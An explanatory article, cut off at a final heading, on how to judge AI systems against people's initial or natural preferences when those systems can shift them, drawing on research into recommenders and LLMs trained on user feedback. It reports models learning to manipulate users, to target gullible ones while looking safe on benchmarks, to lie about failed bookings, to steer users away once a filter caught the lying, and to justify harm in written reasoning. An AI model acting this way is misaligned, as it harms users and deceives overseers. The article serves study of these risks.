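# Judging AI systems against people's initial preferences when the systems can change those preferences

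## What does it mean to judge an AI system against a person's earlier preferences?

Developers usually teach AI systems what to do by recording what people want, such as which answer a user rates higher, which video a viewer clicks on, or which instruction a customer gives. Such a system can also change what people want, so a person's approval may partly result from the system's influence. One proposed remedy is to judge the system against a baseline of preferences it did not shape, either those the person held when the system began to act or those the person would have developed without it.

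*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. Alice made the first request for moments like this, which is a reason to refuse. But people may change their minds, and an assistant that never lets them do so serves them poorly.

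In a second, worse version of the story, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her in routinely eating badly, and in the end she is truly satisfied. Alice might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request. If she is asked at the end whether the assistant has served her well, she will say yes, but her answer is weak evidence because the assistant helped to produce it.

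### Policies, rewards and horizons

Most work on this problem uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which behaviour earns the most reward. At each step, the system observes a state *s* and takes an action *a*. For Alice's assistant, the state might include the time of day, what she has eaten and the conversation so far, and an action might be suggesting a salad or placing an order.

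- A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. It gives the probability of each action in each state.
- A reward function, R(s, a, s′), puts a number on each step, where s′ is the state that comes next. It is the usual stand-in for preferences: the better Alice would rate the step, the higher the number.
- A Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, is the whole decision problem. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the chance of each next state, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there.
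- The optimisation horizon, H, is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training.

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total of R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over a horizon of H steps. If the horizon is one step, sending Alice a soothing message earns the assistant no reward unless she likes the message itself. If it is a hundred steps, the message can also raise the total by letting her enjoy later meals without guilt.

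The standard set-up keeps R fixed, so Alice can't change her mind. Carroll and colleagues therefore write the reward function as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind. The transition function now updates both θ and s, so the assistant's actions can change the person as well as the world. In this dynamic-reward model, the same fast-food order gets one score under Alice's preferences at the first request and another under her preferences at the second. Someone has to decide which score counts, and they do so by choosing a baseline.

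### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

The term "state of mind" is broad, and the assistant could have soothed Alice in two ways. It may have persuaded her that fast food is less dangerous than her doctor thinks. She would then still care about her health as much as before, and accurate information would bring back her old request. Or she may know the risks as well as before but no longer mind them, in which case no fact would bring the request back. Only the second is a change of preference in the strict sense. The first is a change of belief, and if the belief is false, the complaint against the assistant is that it misled her.

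Comparing Alice's requests before and after doesn't show whether her preferences changed or only her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly in practice. Methods that learn rewards from human behaviour tend to confuse them. Applied naively to a weak chess player's moves, such a method may model the player as trying to lose. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) separate the two, at least in their model, which has one variable for preferences and another for beliefs. An AI system's actions can change both.

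"Alice's initial preferences" is also ambiguous because the preferences she states can contradict those inferred from her behaviour, which economists call revealed preferences. Suppose she says on the first day that she wants healthy food, but she ordered burgers most nights in the year before she started using the assistant. A system that infers preferences from behaviour, as recommender systems (the software that picks which videos, posts or products a user sees) do from clicks, would record a preference for burgers. Judged against that baseline, the soothing assistant gave her what she already wanted.

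The dynamic-reward model does not specify which kind to use. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output if someone ran it on that person now. This definition is flexible, but any mistakes the technique makes carry over to the baseline. Asking people for their preferences has problems too, because the way someone records a baseline can change what they record. Kanwal and Tran point to the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment when a description gives its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, even though the probabilities are identical.

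### Changed relative to what?

The claim that the assistant changed Alice's preferences is causal, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot support it. Many people give up on diets without an assistant. If Alice would have given up on hers by the spring anyway, it would be wrong to attribute the change to the assistant. The opposite mistake is easier to miss. If her resolve would have collapsed within a month but the assistant kept it alive with daily encouragement, her preferences at the end would match those at the start. The measured change would be zero even though the assistant had influenced her a great deal.

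Carroll and colleagues accordingly say that any claim of influence must answer the question "relative to what?". Their own answer is an inaction policy, a hypothetical policy that always does nothing. Under it, Alice's preferences would take some course over time. Since chance plays a part, there are many possible courses, each with its own probability, and this distribution is what they call the natural evolution of her reward function. A policy π influences her preferences if it leads to a different distribution:

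P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

The definition is deliberately neutral about whether an influence is good or bad. An assistant that gets Alice to enjoy cooking influences her in the same sense as one that talks her out of caring about her heart. The definition also refers to a course of events that nobody will observe, since Alice either has the assistant or does not.

Experimenters deal with this by using control groups, and choosing a control group means choosing a baseline. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved participants' reported value priorities toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than in a control group that received AI material without a conversation. Those figures measure the combined effect of the conversation and the extra time and reflection that came with it. A comparison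 with a group that received nothing would have measured something different and might have produced a different number.

The natural course of Alice's preferences is only one possible standard. The table lists five, with the verdict under each in the two versions of her story.

| Standard | Whose preferences count | If Alice changed her mind unaided | If the assistant soothed her into it |
|---|---|---|---|
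| Initial | Alice on the day she asked for help | Refuse the order | Refuse the order; the soothing was wrong as well |
| Natural-evolution | Alice as she would have become with no assistant | Place the order | Refuse the order, if she would otherwise have kept to her diet |
| Stepwise | Alice as she is now, followed forward as if the assistant did nothing from here on | Place the order | Each soothing message counts as a shift when the assistant sends it; the later order is fine |
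| Current | Alice at each moment | Place the order | Place the order; each message scores by how she took it at the time |
| Final | Alice at the end | Place the order, if she ends up content with it | Place the order; the soothing was a success |

If Alice changed her mind by herself, only the initial standard requires the assistant to refuse her, and whether that is a fault depends on how seriously one takes her original wish to bind herself. If the assistant influenced her, each standard has a different problem. The assistant has had the longest time to shape her final preferences, so they are the least reliable basis for judging its conduct. It cannot have shaped her initial preferences, but judging by them ignores everything she has learned since. The natural-evolution standard avoids both problems in principle, but its verdict depends on what Alice would have done in circumstances that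 never occurred. The stepwise standard uses only her most recent preferences as a baseline, so after a hundred small nudges, the comparison starts from the preferences that the first ninety-nine produced.

### What a baseline is for

Researchers use baselines in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The simplest is to measure how much a person's preferences have shifted. The shift is the difference between the person's preferences with the system and the baseline preferences. If the baseline is a good estimate of what those preferences would have been without the system, then the system induced the shift.

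A developer can also use the baseline during training, by subtracting from the task reward a penalty that grows as the person's preferences move away from the baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) did this with simulated users. The table instead uses the baseline to score the actions themselves. The two methods can give different results, because an assistant could do everything the initial Alice would have asked of it and still greatly change her preferences.

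The remaining use is to define an influence incentive, which is a property of a training objective and not of any system's record. Under Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition, an objective creates such an incentive if every policy that scores best under it influences the person's preferences, in the sense of the inequality above. If even one top-scoring policy does not influence them, there is no incentive, although training might still produce one that does. A system can also shift people's preferences by accident, with nothing in its objective that favours doing so. A measured shift therefore doesn't prove that the objective creates an influence incentive.

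### Where the idea came from

The notion of a baseline comes from research on side effects, which at first had nothing to do with preferences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, considered agents such as a robot that has to carry a box across a room and may break a vase on the way, because its reward function does not mention vases. Their remedy has the form

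task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets how heavily that counts. A good deal then depends on the baseline state. If it is the starting state, an agent in a simulated conveyor-belt sushi restaurant takes a dish off the belt before a hungry human can eat it, because eating the dish cannot be undone. If it is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing at all, a different oddity appears. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, since the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares the outcome only with what would have followed had the agent skipped its latest action. Combined with a suitable measure *d* and a look ahead at delayed effects, it avoided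 both behaviours in the researchers' small test worlds.

If we replace the vase with a person's preferences, these three baselines become the initial, natural-evolution and stepwise standards in the table. Carroll and colleagues drew this parallel in their 2022 paper on recommender systems. The parallel is useful but imperfect, because nothing is lost if a vase stays the same forever, whereas a person whose preferences never change is missing something. An agent that protected Alice's initial preferences the way the other agent protected the sushi would have reason to stop her from ever changing her mind.

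The worry that made this idea urgent owes much to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* warned that the algorithms that choose social media content, built to maximise clicks, do better by making users more predictable than by catering to their existing tastes. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the warning and lists among the open problems how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. The argument about incentives is strong, but the claim about what deployed systems were doing went beyond the evidence. The 2022 paper, which Russell co-wrote, acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

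Researchers were still reworking the idea in 2026. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, so there is no finished set of preferences that an AI system could leave untouched. They would instead limit how a system may change a person, and one of their tests is whether the person, looking back at the end, endorses how things went. Alice's soothing assistant might well pass that test, which is presumably why they add others, including limits on manipulation. In the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), assistants that pull users back toward their own past values slow the users' adaptation to a changing society. The harm arises because the assistants pull each user toward a running average of what that user has valued so far, which lags behind the user's current values.

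## Why would a system trained to please people change what they want?

A system trained on people's approval can raise its score by doing more of what they already like or by changing them so that they like what it does. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two because it records only the score. Whether training rewards changing people depends largely on whose judgement determines the score at each step and on how far into the future the training counts scores.

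### The real-time objective

The dynamic-reward model formalizes both conditions. Carroll and colleagues write it as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with the set Θ of states of mind the person could reach. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

The model leaves open which R_θ should score a given step. A natural choice is the person's state of mind at that step, θₜ, which gives the real-time objective:

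U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

This is the "current" standard from Alice's story, added up over the horizon. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning maximise something close to it, because they earn a reward for each click and users click according to their tastes at the time. Probably nobody chose this objective on principle, but it sounds fair, since the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it.

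Carroll and colleagues use a toy example to show what can go wrong. At each step, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if the system then does nothing, he goes back to normal. When Bob is normal, he scores exposure at −100 and doing nothing at 10. When he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 100 and doing nothing at −100.

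Suppose the system exposes Bob at every step. The normal Bob judges the first step and gives it −100. The converted Bob judges all the later steps and gives each one +100. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H if the system does nothing.

| Horizon (steps) | Always expose Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

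With three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted. The normal Bob would object to every step, but his objection is counted only once in the total.

One could object that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first exposure much lower than −100, and lower still as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets the normal Bob vote strategically against his later self. If the converted Bob may do the same, he raises his own scores in response, and the two keep adjusting their scores without end. A more basic problem is that a training algorithm adds the scores together, which makes sense only if 100 points from the converted Bob are worth as much as 100 points from the normal Bob. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can make such comparisons.

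The incentive also exists whether or not the change is good for the person. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges. The best policy is again to influence her, and many people would approve of it.

### When influence pays in general

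Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It applies to a decision problem with finitely many states and actions that meets these conditions:

- The person has exactly two possible reward functions and starts with one of them.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The person acquires the other reward function only if the system takes a particular influencing action, in a state that it can reach.
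- The change is permanent.

Over an unlimited future, some policy may earn a higher average real-time reward per step from a person whose preferences have changed than any policy can earn without ever changing them. If the gap exceeds a fixed margin, every policy that is best under the real-time objective changes the person's preferences when the horizon is long enough. The objective then creates an influence incentive, as defined earlier.

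If changing someone's preferences lowers the system's score once by C and then raises it by g per step, the change increases the total score over H steps once gH exceeds C. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Constant exposure scores 90 more per step than doing nothing, except that the first step scores 200 less than the later ones. It therefore has the higher total score once H exceeds 200/90, or about 2.2 steps.

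The assumption that a changed person would be easier to please is fairly weak, since most people could probably become less fussy about something. The theorem also makes a stronger assumption, that influence always works and lasts forever. Real persuasion often fails or fades, so the system may have to keep spending effort on it, and then g could be small or negative. The theorem also describes the best policies, which training may never find.

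### Shorter and longer horizons

Some researchers had recommended shortening a system's horizon to reduce its incentive to influence people now for reward later. Others had found influence incentives in systems with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by pointing out that lengthening the horizon has several effects, some of which strengthen the incentive to influence people and some of which weaken it.

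A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people. If persuading someone takes twenty steps, a system that trains over ten cannot carry out the plan or learn that it increases its reward. A longer horizon also leaves more time to benefit from a change, as with Bob. But influence can have downsides that appear late, and a system with a short horizon ignores them.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of influence that lowers later rewards. A recommender can show a user either solid news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first, but the user becomes disillusioned and gives lower rewards from then on. If the recommender maximizes reward over a single step, its best choice is clickbait, which changes the user's state of mind. With a longer horizon it does better to show news, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.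 Even then, if an episode lasts exactly two steps, the best policy shows news first and clickbait second, because there are no later rewards to lose.

A one-step horizon rules out slow manipulation but still allows quick influence, and can even favour it. Lengthening the horizon has its own risk. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical platform that has its recommender plan further ahead to get rid of clickbait, but the recommender could then learn how to make users addicted.

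The best horizon may not even lie at one end of the range. In another of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as its benefits wear off. It earns more in total than doing nothing only when the horizon is between six and fifteen steps. A developer who tested horizons of five and twenty would find no incentive at either and might wrongly conclude that ten was safe. They also construct a case in which influence earns more than doing nothing at every odd horizon and at no even one, although they don't expect real systems to behave like that.

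### Tampering with the user

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in a decision problem. Unlike the dynamic-reward model, it doesn't need numbers for what people like or how they change. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, and an arrow from X to Y means that Y depends on X. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents such a diagram for media recommendation.

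In the simplest version, the recommendation and the user's click history determine the next click, and the click determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this leaves something out. Imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, and the other saw friends in the photos. Their click histories are identical, but the first is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for the user's hidden interests. Since reading can change people's interests, it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the interests that follow. Together these arrows make a path:

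recommendation → the user's later interests → later clicks → later reward

Such a path gives the system an "instrumental control incentive" over the user's interests, a term Kasirzadeh and Evans take from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Roughly, it means that the system could change its reward by controlling those interests. The diagram doesn't show which way the system would push the user, or whether pushing would be worthwhile.

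This notion differs from Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive, which doesn't require the change itself to increase reward. For example, the one-step clickbait recommender has an influence incentive because all its best policies disillusion the user. But the disillusionment comes after the only reward that counts, so the recommender gains nothing from it, and the single-step diagram has no path from interests to reward. Remedies that stop a system from gaining reward through that path, such as path-specific objectives, don't by themselves prevent by-products like this.

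Kasirzadeh and Evans call exploiting the path "user tampering", and they distinguish it from tampering with the reward function. A system tampers with its reward function if it alters the rule that turns events into scores, for example by making each click count double. In user tampering, the rule stays at one point per click, and the system alters the person who clicks. They conclude that existing remedies for reward tampering don't carry over to user tampering. For example, one remedy makes the system judge future outcomes by its current reward function, but that function already gives a point for every click, including those of a user whom the system has polarised.

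They built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would learn user tampering. A recommender recommended 30 posts to a simulated user, each left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and earned a point per click. The five types of user ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user, for example, clicked on left-wing posts 40% of the time and on the others 10%.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also made the users susceptible to polarisation, drawing loosely on research which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user multiplied that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing posts in the same way. The recommender's only data were how many posts of each kind it had shown and how many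 the user had clicked on.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates from trial and error how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts to a user who was now further to the left. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the same phases appeared with types of user that were not in its training. Centrists were the exception. The simulation gave them no weakness to exploit, so the recommender showed them posts in proportion to their initial tastes.

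Tampering with users' preferences gained the system surprisingly few clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with random recommendations and with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with the most successful kind of post. They describe the simple rule's total reward as similar to that of the learned policy. In a rough calculation for the strong-left user, showing eight right-wing posts loses about 2.4 clicks but raises the chance of a click on left-wing posts from 40% to about 61% on average. The last fifteen recommendations then bring in about 3.2 extra clicks, so the net gain is less than one click per episode.

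Even so, training produced the tampering policy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. They had deliberately used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, even when its advantage is small. Large platforms use versions based on neural networks, which lack that guarantee and might miss such a small gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built the users' weakness into the simulation, so the results don't show how often real users have one. They do show that a recommender can learn to exploit such a weakness without being given the information that preferences can change.

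### Incentives that the training process reveals

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a system doesn't always ignore influence that pays off later, even when its developer trains it to maximize only its next reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender's inputs are its readers, and it can change them by altering what a given reader is interested in or who the readers are.

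A system can also raise its average approval by changing who uses it. If a site's inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the remaining readers are easier to predict and please, so average approval rises even though the service is no better and nobody's preferences have changed. Anyone who compared the average preferences of all users before and after would wrongly conclude that people's preferences had shifted.

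Krueger and colleagues call an incentive revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough training, and hidden if it would not. They built simple tests to tell the two apart. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point at the next step. They trained the agent to count only its present reward, so it should always defect.

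With an ordinary learning algorithm, it almost always did. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations, although their objective was the same as before. This is probably because learners that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from it when the selection took place, so the process copied them.

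A system can also fail the test without selection between learners. Q-learning with no weight on future rewards cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Such an agent usually repeats its last action, so it tends to be cooperating when it receives the reward for earlier cooperation, and its estimates wrongly credit the current action.

These results further weaken the case for short horizons. Even if a developer writes a one-step horizon into the objective, the training process as a whole may select for a longer one. A company selects in a similar way when it runs several versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one with the most satisfied users, whatever horizon each version has.

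Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected which readers stayed. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster than with ordinary training, and readers' interests moved further from where they had started. But when the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift only above about 60% accuracy, and less below it. This fits the idea that a system must be fairly capable before it can exploit such an incentive.

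One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner gets any later benefit from one learner's influence on its users. It brought cooperation close to normal levels in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Language models trained on user feedback

With chatbots, unlike the recommenders above, a user rates an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence the rating. In Bob's case, if the converted Bob does the scoring, a single exposure immediately earns 100, while doing nothing earns 10. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. A single answer can win such a comparison through flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission.

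Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train on users' ratings directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

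- In therapy-like chats, users wanted to do something harmful and liked it when the chatbot supported them. The model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.
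- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience, so changing a user's decision in one turn could bring the model a higher rating in the next. Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the setup is unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly gave users what they already wanted, and in the booking task it misled them about a fact. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on ratings produces manipulation and deceit, but much weaker evidence that it changes preferences in the strict sense.

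Its most worrying result came from a further version of the therapy chats, in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm with those users and behaved properly with the rest. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users could also miss such behaviour, because 98% of them would show no effect.

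The remedies Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the filter stopped the lying, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, which could easily reassure a developer who read it.

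If longer horizons make influence more worthwhile, training over more turns should produce more of it. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps but saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible but would mean that the experiment did not test the prediction.

A year later, in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people picked the better of two messages, and the model then trained on the winners. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table gives the share of messages that a separate model, GPT-4o, flagged as problematic before and after training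 with this variant.

| Task and problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

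Nine of the ten figures rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. But most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. The link between success and dishonesty is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.5% of the time, yet they misrepresented products about 40% more often. Llama's won 55.9% of the time and misrepresented products 14% more often.

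Nobody in these audiences changed their preferences either. Each simulated person kept a fixed character and judged a pair of messages once, so the models could learn which messages win but not how to make an audience easier to win over. To show that models learn to change their audience in this way, an experiment would need users whose preferences change over many conversations and a record of what those preferences would have been without the models' influence.

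Both experiments rely on simulated users, which is a weakness. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users have quirks, such as agreeing with a model's mistakes, that a model can learn to exploit during training. Some of what looks like manipulation of people could therefore be manipulation of a simulator. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales text to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the success rate with simulated customers. Williams and colleagues ran no such check because it would have exposed real people to harmful advice.

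Developers have begun to train models over whole conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for training AI agents, describes a system called UserRL, in which models practise on simulated users in tasks that include persuasion. Its designers experimented with rewards for single turns and for entire conversations. When the reward covers an entire conversation, a model can increase its total reward by accepting a worse reaction now for a better one later, as it would in converting Bob.

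Approval can also come to reward different behavior when the people giving it have not changed. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model can skew the data it learns from. Suppose a model's better answers also happen to promote a certain brand. Raters choose them for their quality, but a comparison records only which answer won, not why. Training then rewards the promotion along with the quality, and the model promotes the brand more often. Because the raters' preferences are the same as at the start, a baseline that tracked only those preferences would not detect the change.

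Evidence from deployed products is more limited, apart from measurements of their effects on users. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote well-being, notes that OpenAI has rolled back updates that made its models too flattering, and treats sycophancy as a predictable result of training on short-term approval. These cases fit the clickbait example better than Bob's, because flattery pleases users immediately and a model can learn it with a horizon of a single answer. Only a longer horizon would include the loss of trust that follows.

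## How much do AI systems change people's preferences in practice?

Researchers have measured how chatbots and social media feeds affect real people, usually by asking them the same questions before and after they use the system. Suppose that a group of people rate their support for a policy at 50 out of 100 on average, use an AI assistant for a month, and then rate it at 58. Compared with their initial preferences, they have moved 8 points. But suppose that the researchers decided by lot who got the assistant, and that the people who went without it moved from 50 to 55 over the same month. The users would probably have reached about 55 anyway, so the assistant induced a shift of only 3 points:

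(58 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 3

The other 5 points might come from the news, from second thoughts or from having answered the question before. A before-and-after comparison uses the initial-preference baseline, so it counts all 8 points. The control group gives an estimate of the natural-evolution baseline. Assignment to the groups has to be random because people who choose to use an assistant may already be more likely to change their minds.

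A control group gives this baseline only as an average, so we can't use it to learn what Alice would have wanted without her assistant. An average shift of 3 points could mean that everyone moved by 3, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

An experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the two baselines. In it, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about money, health or relationships, in conversations of five to ten turns. For two thirds of the participants, the chatbot had secret instructions, some harmful, such as encouraging emotional dependence or unnecessary spending, and others benign, such as recommending rest or cheaper options. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement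 from 0 to 100.

Shen and colleagues report that people whose chatbot had a hidden aim moved 5.83 points towards it on average, while those whose chatbot had none moved 1.44 points. The difference, about 4.4 points, is the induced shift. However, their averages for the separate groups and their average of 3.3 for all participants both imply that the hidden-aim figure should be about 4.2 rather than 5.83. That would make the induced shift nearer 3 points, which is borderline statistically significant.

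The evidence is much stronger for chatbots with harmful aims. Participants who talked to one moved about 10 points in the intended direction, while those with a benign chatbot moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with much of the benign advice and so had little room to move. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user made no significant difference. The experiment measured beliefs in a single session and did not follow up with participants.

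If a model could predict how much a conversation would influence someone, developers might need fewer experiments on people. Shen and colleagues had four models predict each participant's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. According to the abstract, models underestimate the shifts, but when they weren't given participants' personal details, only GPT-4o clearly underestimated them. The actual average change was 3.3 points, and GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini 5.5 and Llama 6.1.

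The errors for individuals were large. GPT-4o's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to larger errors, was 20 points. Predicting no change for anyone would have given an error of about 22.6 points, so reading the conversation helped only a little. The models were also predicting the total change in a person's rating. To find how much of that change the chatbot caused, a developer would still need to know how the rating would have changed without the chatbot.

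### How much answers vary by themselves

In the same experiment, the ratings of people whose chatbot had no hidden aim changed by close to zero on average, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 22 points. Many people's ratings therefore moved a long way within minutes without any steering. Ordinary advice may have changed some of their minds, but people also place themselves rather imprecisely on a 100-point scale.

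In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation over a longer period, without trying to influence participants. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, their drinking and the years of life they stood to gain. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

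On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. That may sound modest, but a before-and-after comparison roughly doubles it, because either answer may be the unusual one. If someone departs from their usual answer 10% of the time at random, the chance that two of their answers differ is

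2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%

If a person choosing between two options mistakenly picks the one they don't prefer 6% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that they choose differently when asked again is about 11%. With a 20% error rate, it is 32%. At that rate, someone who compared a person's choices before and after a month with an assistant could find almost a third of them reversed even though the person's preferences had not changed.

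This makes influence on a single person very hard to detect. Suppose a user answers 60 such questions before and after using an assistant, and the 10% rate applies. Random variation alone would change about 11 answers, give or take 3. If the assistant caused another 3 changes, the total would still be within the range expected from random variation.

Larger groups help because random changes in different people tend to cancel out. If individual changes have a standard deviation of σ and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is σ√(2/n). Researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a shift about 2.8 times the standard error. With σ = 22, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, they need about 840 people in each group to have that chance of detecting a 3-point shift, and about 7,600 for a 1-point shift. Asking several questions and measuring people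 repeatedly beforehand reduces these numbers. But even if a very large experiment finds an average shift of 1 point, researchers can't tell from it which people's preferences shifted.

Noise probably doesn't explain all the variation in the kidney choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models differed somewhat more when the sessions were further apart. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices. Keswani and colleagues concede that the choices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. This is a problem for using initial preferences as a baseline, because people may not yet have formed a view when they answer on the first day.

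### What one conversation can do

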